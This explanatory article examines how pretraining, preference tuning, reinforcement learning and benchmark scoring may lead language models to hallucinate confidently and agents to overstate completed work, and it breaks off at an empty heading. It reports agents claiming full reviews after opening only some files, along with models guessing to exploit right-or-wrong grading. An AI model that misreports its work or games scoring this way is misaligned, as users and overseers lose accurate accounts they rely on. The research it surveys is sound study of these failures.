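# Whether training objectives make AI systems overstate completeness or acknowledge uncertainty

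## What does it mean for an AI answer to overstate completeness or acknowledge uncertainty?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers use these models to build assistants, which answer questions, and agents, which carry out longer jobs such as reading files or changing code and then report on what they did. The reader usually has little besides the text to go on. If the model lacks an answer, or the agent has left part of the job undone, it may or may not say so, and models differ widely in how often they do. Training is an obvious possible cause, because developers reward models for some outputs over others, and those rewards can end up favoring text that sounds confident or looks finished.

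In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

An AI agent can also overstate how much work it has done. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review the 40 files of a payments program for security holes. The agent opens 25 of them, finds two holes, and reports that it has reviewed the whole program. This example is invented, but in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that such reports were common when they gave agents similar review tasks in their test suite, OverclaimBench.

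### Four things that can come apart

The birthday case involves four things that can differ: the actual date, the probabilities the model computes, the text it writes, and what a reader infers from that text. Before the model writes each piece of text, it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, so one date may get 4% and another 2%. The text gives only a date, and a reader will most likely infer that the model had learned it somewhere.

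The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that its probability was spread across many dates, because it would have repeated a date that had nearly all the probability. The replies showed no sign of this uncertainty, and each looked just as a correct answer would have.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far readers' confidence in a model's answers differs from the model's own probabilities. For multiple-choice exam questions, they used the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned to the four options. For trivia questions, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Across the main experiments, 301 people saw the questions and the models' explanations, but not the probabilities, and estimated how likely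 each answer was to be correct. People who read the models' default explanations tended to overestimate this likelihood. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Readers judged the answers noticeably better when the wording matched the model's probability, with doubtful language for less certain answers. The models are now old and the size of the gap may well have changed, but the result shows that a model can compute a useful signal of doubt and then leave it out of the text it writes.

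The agent's report has the same layers, except that what the agent did takes the place of truth. The session log shows that it opened 25 of 40 files, a work coverage of 62.5%. Smyth and colleagues point out that this log is already in the agent's context, the text available to the model while it writes. A model may get a birthday wrong because it never learned the date, but a false report of a full review is harder to explain that way, since the model could have checked the record of opened files.

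### Confidence and completeness

An answer overstates completeness when it implies that the agent did more of the work than it did, or that the answer covers more of the subject than it does. This differs from overstating confidence, which means presenting a claim as known to be true when the model had weak grounds for it.

An agent can overstate its confidence without overstating how much work it did, and the reverse. If the agent opened 25 of the 40 files, it might report that accurately but add that those 25 are certainly free of further holes. If they are not, it has overstated its confidence but not its coverage. It might instead write that it went through all 40 files and that the two holes are probably the only ones. It has then misreported its work, even though it hedges about the holes and may be right about them. Smyth and colleagues therefore define their measure so that it does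 not depend on whether the delivered work is correct.

Ordinary answers can also be accurate on each item but wrong about completeness. If someone asks for every side effect of a drug and gets six out of fifteen under the heading "full list", each item may be true and well supported, but the heading is false. A fact-checker who only checked the items one by one would miss the error.

Five terms describe what a model does when it lacks an answer, may not give one, or has not finished.

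| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The model gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer | "I don't know when he was born." |
| Refusal | The model declines because a rule or safety policy forbids the request, whether or not it has the answer | "I can't help you break into someone else's account." |
| Hedging | The model answers and marks its doubt in words | "He was probably born in October, but I'm not sure." |
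| Overclaiming | The agent reports work, or a level of completion, that its own record contradicts | "I reviewed all 40 files and found two security holes." |
| Undisclosed omission | The agent leaves part of the task undone and does not mention it, without an explicit false claim | "I found two security holes, described below." |

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) say a model abstains when it has no sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for instance because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise, and refuses when answering would be unsafe. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention more broadly, including refusals over potential harm and expressions of uncertainty. It also counts replies like "I can't answer the question, but I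 suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, which the table would class as hedging. A model that follows strict safety rules but bluffs about facts could therefore have a high abstention rate under the broad definition and a very low one under the narrow definition.

Whether a response counts as overclaiming or undisclosed omission depends on its wording, and the distinction arguably makes little practical difference. Someone who asks for a review of 40 files and gets back "I found two security holes" will assume that the agent looked at all 40. Smyth and colleagues therefore also report the two together, as "misleading" responses, and contrast them with "admission", where the agent discloses the gap. Researchers can apply all these labels by comparing the agent's report with a log, without deciding whether the model in any sense meant to deceive.

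"Hallucination", the usual word for confident falsehoods, mostly concerns confidence rather than completeness. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, such as the three birthdays. Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on the facts about the world or the material in the prompt, while whether it is an overclaim depends on the agent's own record of its actions.

### How developers train a model

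Asking whether training causes any of this means asking about several quite different procedures, each of which pushes the model towards something else.

Pretraining comes first. It produces the base model, and its objective is to give as high a probability as possible to the next piece of text, or token, in a huge collection of writing. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, write the quantity to maximise for a text of $T$ tokens as

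$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the collection. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, shows what this looks like. Llama 3.1 405B Base, given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplied George W. Bush and then ran on through state governors, an executive order and remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the Llama 3.1 family, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

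Post-training covers everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised examples. The model is trained to assign high probability to the demonstrated response, given the prompt. The formula is nearly the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the response count. It doesn't check whether the model had the knowledge behind a demonstrated answer. The model learns to answer obscure questions firmly if the person who wrote the examples did so, and it learns to say "I don't know" if the examples include that.

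Preference tuning trains the model towards responses that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers train a separate reward model to give the preferred response a higher score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Lambert gives the objective as

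$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the model $\pi$ for drifting away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty is there because the score is at best a proxy for what anyone wants, and a model pushed too hard towards a proxy will find ways to score well that nobody intended. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.

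Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, or RLVR, rewards the model when an automatic check finds the answer correct. For code, the check is often whether the program passes its tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, provides a typical small example. Its final stage used two sets of mathematics problems and prompts containing instructions that a program can verify. In the usual set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, the reward is zero at every step until the response ends, when the model receives a single reward for the whole response. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a sound derivation, and if "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, guessing can only help.

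The training stages differ greatly in scale, and the mix keeps changing. According to Lambert, the 2022 recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 supervised examples, followed by RLHF. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. RLVR was central to DeepSeek R1's recipe, though post-training still took only about 5% of the computation. For some 2026 models, developers train several specialist versions with a great deal of reinforcement learning, then train one final model to acquire the specialists' skills. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full recipes, so if one commercial assistant hedges less than another, an outsider can seldom tell which stage caused the difference.

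### Calibration

Calling a model overconfident requires a standard for the right amount of confidence. The usual standard is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer given with 70% confidence doesn't show that the model is overconfident, since three in ten such answers should be wrong.

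Calibration error measures the departure from this standard. The evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total, and ECE stands for expected calibration error.

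If a model gives five answers with 100% confidence and four are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those answers. If it gives another five with 40% confidence and three are right, or 60%, it is underconfident by 20 points on those. Each group holds half of the ten answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

The same ten answers also show how easily the measure can mislead. If they are all put in one group, the average confidence and the share correct are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. A model that attached 70% to every answer would also score zero, but its reader could not tell the better five from the worse five. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) raise both problems in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that researchers rarely justify the groups they choose.

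They also distinguish between kinds of confidence, which casual talk of "well-calibrated models" tends not to do. Confidence can mean the probabilities that the model computes, the confidence it states, as in "I am 80% sure", or behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another. Users see only the text, so the computed probabilities matter to them only to the extent that the text reflects those probabilities.

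Calibration is of little use for judging completeness, because the log shows definitively whether the agent opened all 40 files. The useful measurements are how much of the work the agent did and whether it reports what it left undone.

### Caution has a cost

A model that never overstates anything would be easy to build. Kalai and colleagues mention the degenerate case of a model that answers "I don't know" to every prompt, which makes no errors but is useless. Blanket hedging is not much better, because if "probably" appears in every sentence, readers can't use it to decide which sentences to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as a calibration failure, just as they do constant certainty.

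AI models differ widely in how often they guess rather than abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that shares its title with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks slightly higher on the share of all questions answered correctly, but of the questions each model attempted, it got about 24% right, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Because these are different models, the two-point difference in overall accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the extra abstentions. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it answered.

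An agent can report its work honestly and still be useless. If it is asked to read 40 files, it doesn't overclaim by opening none and saying so, or by reading 39 and naming the one it skipped. Both reports would get full marks on a measure of honesty alone, so we also need to measure how much work the agent did.

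## Why does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues explain separately why models start making things up and why they keep doing it. Pretraining produces a model that will invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Theorems support the explanation of pretraining, while the explanation of post-training is an argument about incentives with thinner evidence.

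### Errors begin in pretraining

A base model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, like the model mentioned earlier, or by only reciting error-free training text. Either way, it would be bad at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask what errors to expect from a model that matches those probabilities reasonably well.

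They compare writing valid statements with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in this test come from the training distribution, which they assume is error-free, and half are random picks from all plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that

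$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, compares the model's total probability for the statements above the cut-off with their total probability in real text.

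The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. An error above the cut-off has a weight of only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as much. A valid statement below the cut-off has received too little probability from the model. When $\delta$ is small, the model still gives everything below the cut-off about the right total probability. The valid statements there can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, so the rest must belong to errors.

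Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the statements above the cut-off had too much probability overall, scaling down their probabilities would improve the model's training score. This is an easy change, so training should find it. $\delta$ measures calibration in a weaker sense than the calibration error described earlier, because it uses only one cut-off.

For example, suppose the training text leaves out the birthdays of some group of people, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability, 1/365, falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as an error, which is wrong for the true dates that make up half the test. Each person has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or about 99.5%. The model's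 actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training set. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

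The singleton rate matters because it estimates how many facts are missing from the data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. The proof doesn't need the model to be wrong about facts that appear only once in the data, since a model could memorise a fact from a single appearance.

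In full, the bound holds with at least 99% probability and is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - s_N , \qquad s_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} ,$$

where $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $K$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, and $s_N$ is a correction for the number of training examples, $N$. This correction is large unless there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta$ at zero, a million birthday examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every fact in the data and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest.

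This extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and "I don't know" replies. According to the newer theorem, adding plenty of those replies to the training text wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. A calibrated model would learn to give them about as often as they appear in the text, and would still guess at unknown facts the rest of the time.

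Some well-known hallucinations need another explanation. Models often invent references, even though published works usually get several mentions online and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the paper's revised version, published in *Nature*. Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

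A finished assistant still need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large because it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. It is therefore a badly calibrated predictor of text, though the confidence it states to users can still be well calibrated.

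### Guessing costs nothing under right-or-wrong grading

Post-training can move a model away from the probabilities of ordinary text, so it could in principle teach the model to abstain when it lacks an answer. Whether that pays depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

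$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p ,$$

while abstaining earns 0. Answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. On 3,650 birthday questions, a model that picked dates at random would earn about 10 points on average, and its 3,640 wrong answers would cost it nothing.

The previous section's comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini couldn't separate the effect of guessing from other differences between the models. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues come closer by giving a single model, GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA under two prompts. With the ordinary prompt, it answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. The second prompt added that abstaining earned nothing and that the model should always make its best guess. With that prompt, it answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong.

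Under right-or-wrong grading, the instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's score by almost 6 percentage points, enough to move it ahead of o4-mini. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%, but when both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. However, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers more than tripled, and only about one in ten of its extra answers was right.

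### Confidence targets

The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target $t$ and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying through by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So the model should answer only if its chance of being right, $p$, exceeds the target, $t$.

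At a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2; the *Nature* version corrects this.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The right choice for the model that is 60% sure changes with the target as follows.

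| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would average only 0.6 by answering, so it again abstains.

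Some entrance exams, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question and including it in the mainstream AI benchmarks that developers already care about, not only in separate hallucination tests.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. If the penalty is undisclosed, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty happens to be high, so the lower-scoring model hasn't necessarily chosen badly. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across penalties, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

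### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks behind four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BBH, which mostly test reasoning and specialist knowledge; MATH and Omni-MATH, which test mathematics; IFEval, which tests instruction following; SWE-bench, which tests software repair; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields.

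WildBench was the one partial exception. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply gets 5 or 6 even if it contains hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their prominence. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and some of them include questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer, such as one that describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Newer tests such as AA-Omniscience penalise wrong answers. Abstaining also makes little sense for some of the nine, since a model asked to write a summary without commas isn't missing a fact.

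The argument that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing fits SWE-bench well. An agent that reports it couldn't repair the program gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair and calls it finished, so the scoring gives no credit for honesty about an unfinished job.

### From benchmarks to training

A benchmark score changes a model only if someone acts on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do so throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and training methods and decide which version to release. If two versions differ only in how often they guess, the one that guesses more gets the better score and is more likely to be kept.

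They illustrate this with an experiment on four leading models of early 2026. For each SimpleQA question, the model wrote two answers and then judged whether they agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows average scores with and without this consistency check, first as plain accuracy and then with 1 point deducted for each error, a penalty stated in the prompt.

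| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty score, no check | Penalty score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who chose by accuracy would drop the check for all four models, and one who chose by the penalty score would keep it. The scoring rule can therefore change which version looks better, but this comparison doesn't show how often developers face that choice or how they make it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most SimpleQA questions, while the popular benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. That is some evidence that developers don't always choose by accuracy.

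The link is much more direct in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the training reward usually has the same form as the benchmark score, so the calculation above applies to the reward itself. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 theoretical survey, extends the argument to the reward models used in preference tuning. If a reward model scores confidence and detail above accuracy, training against it should produce more detailed fabrications. Whether this happens depends on what the reward model has learned to favour, which the theory alone can't settle. Even with a plain 1-or-0 reward, the calculation shows which strategy is best, but not that training will find it.

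Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the effects of a lack of knowledge from those of an incentive to guess. He argues that Kalai and colleagues name both as causes but don't test them separately. He tested twelve versions of openly available models, from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that didn't exist.

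Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking explicitly for citations also raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, but it didn't, even after he added three more models. His verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because models that had merely learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

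### Can a model tell when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only continues patterns in text. It has no access to the world, so it can't detect when it lacks facts. Where its training data is thin, it produces something that sounds right. On their view, better scoring might change the style of the model's answers, but the model still couldn't work out when to abstain. They favour an outside checker, which they call a Licensing Oracle, that compares each claim with a structured body of facts and blocks the claims that fail. In their experiments, this prevented all false answers.

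Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining produces errors, and their theorem covers any kind of model, including transformers. An outside checker with the right facts can catch errors, but that doesn't show that training can't reduce them.

The disagreement is over whether a model has any usable signal of what it doesn't know. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know", but object that it will do so by imitating a pattern instead of detecting a gap in its knowledge. The GPT-5-mini results count against the stronger version of this claim, that the model has no such signal. About 43% of the answers it gave were right when it was free to abstain, compared with only about 22% when it was instructed to guess. So it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, which it couldn't have done without some signal of which questions those were. The signal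 is far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, and for obscure facts an outside source may well be the only reliable fix.

### Does stating a penalty change behaviour without training?

Telling models about a different incentive might be enough if they have a usable signal and are only responding to the wrong incentive, but the results are mixed. In the experiment on the four leading models, Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated target rose. When errors lost 1 point, stating this penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, without the consistency check. But the models still answered too often when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the check, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

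Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely changed how often they answered as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. They told the models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and tested ten models on HLE, with further tests on science questions from GPQA and school mathematics. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

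Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal rule to the models' answers, discarding any whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On HLE with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09, and all ten models improved. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it. That may be right, but all ten scores were still negative, and a model that always abstained would have scored zero. Much of the gain could have come from answering less, and the stated confidence was much too high on these questions.

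The two experiments used different questions, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller or cheaper models, either of which might explain the gap. The prompt's wording also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they tried, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A developer who tried only the original wording would have wrongly concluded that Gemma couldn't do this. The researchers kept the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that threshold, so the result shows what careful prompting can achieve, not what an ordinary user would see.

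### Do users want more abstention?

People might not want to use even a model that responded perfectly to stated penalties. *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an opinion essay in Live Science, predicts that users would rapidly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. The essay calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, but they give no estimate for everyday queries, and their 20% figure for birthdays was only an illustration. The prediction about users is also untested. It is plausible, though, because a company that loses customers to a competitor whose chatbot guesses more has a reason to prefer guessing, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that reason.

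Kalai and colleagues let the level of caution vary with the use. They note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so a model that adjusts to stated stakes could guess freely about the acronym and abstain on the weight limit. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions. The company running a chatbot could state one for them. *I-CALM* (2026) takes this approach, leaving the model unchanged and adding to the prompt payoffs for answering and abstaining, along with instructions to be humble and truthful. Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, and a developer deciding this for millions of users has little to go on except which answers people seem to prefer.

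## What do human preference ratings teach models about sounding sure and thorough?

In preference tuning, raters who can't easily check the facts have to judge an answer by what they can see, such as how confident it sounds and how much it appears to cover. Tuning can amplify even a slight preference for confident, thorough-seeming answers until the model gives them almost every time.

### From paired choices to a reward

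To train a reward model, developers need to turn many choices between pairs of responses into a score for any single response. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, they usually do this with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

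$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and if the gap is 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices that raters made. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write the loss for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\bigr),$$

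where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. Whether either response is true affects this loss only if it affected the rater's choice.

The tuning objective given earlier, expected reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model, has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

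where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shifting a little probability from one response to another changes both the reward and the penalty. At the optimum no such shift can help, so $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula. Solving for $r$ instead gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, which is how direct preference optimisation can do without a separate reward model.

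### How a 60% preference can become a 98% habit

Suppose a model is initially equally likely to word an answer confidently or cautiously, and raters prefer the confident version 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the confident version by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The tuned model therefore gives the confident version about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

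With the same $\beta$, even a 55% preference for the confident wording would lead the model to use it 88% of the time, and a 52% preference would lead the model to use it 69% of the time. If the starting model used the confident wording only 10% of the time, a 60% preference would still raise that to about 87%.

The tuned model would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split only if $\beta = 1$ and the two responses started out equally likely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the less popular response almost disappears. It proposes a different penalty under which the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences.

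The same arithmetic applies to an answer's claims. If raters favour one of two rival answers 60% of the time, the tuned model may put 98% of its probability on that answer, far more than the evidence justifies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) mentions preference collapse as a possible reason post-trained models are worse calibrated than their base models.

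The 98% figure applies at the optimum, and real training usually stops well short of that. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. The example assumes that raters prefer confident wording, which has to be checked against data.

### Raters overlook errors in assertive answers

In the first experiment of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored responses by chat models of the time on a 1 to 5 scale, using whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked specific errors in the same responses. Declining a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. The experiment put refusal and abstention in the same category, so an honest "I don't know" could plausibly have lowered the score more than a confident mistake.

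In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously or assertively and hid these instructions from the raters. They also checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding responses in which the model declined to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
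|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the assertive responses had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers flagged less than a third as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. They missed errors even though they had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers concede that their labels aren't a perfectly unbiased standard, but it would take a lot of bias to explain why the crowdworkers' ranking was the reverse of theirs.

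Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. That alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, because better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary, and it is weak evidence about training because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF. The evidence about raters is less dated, because how people check answers has probably changed less since 2023 than the models have.

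### The pull of longer answers

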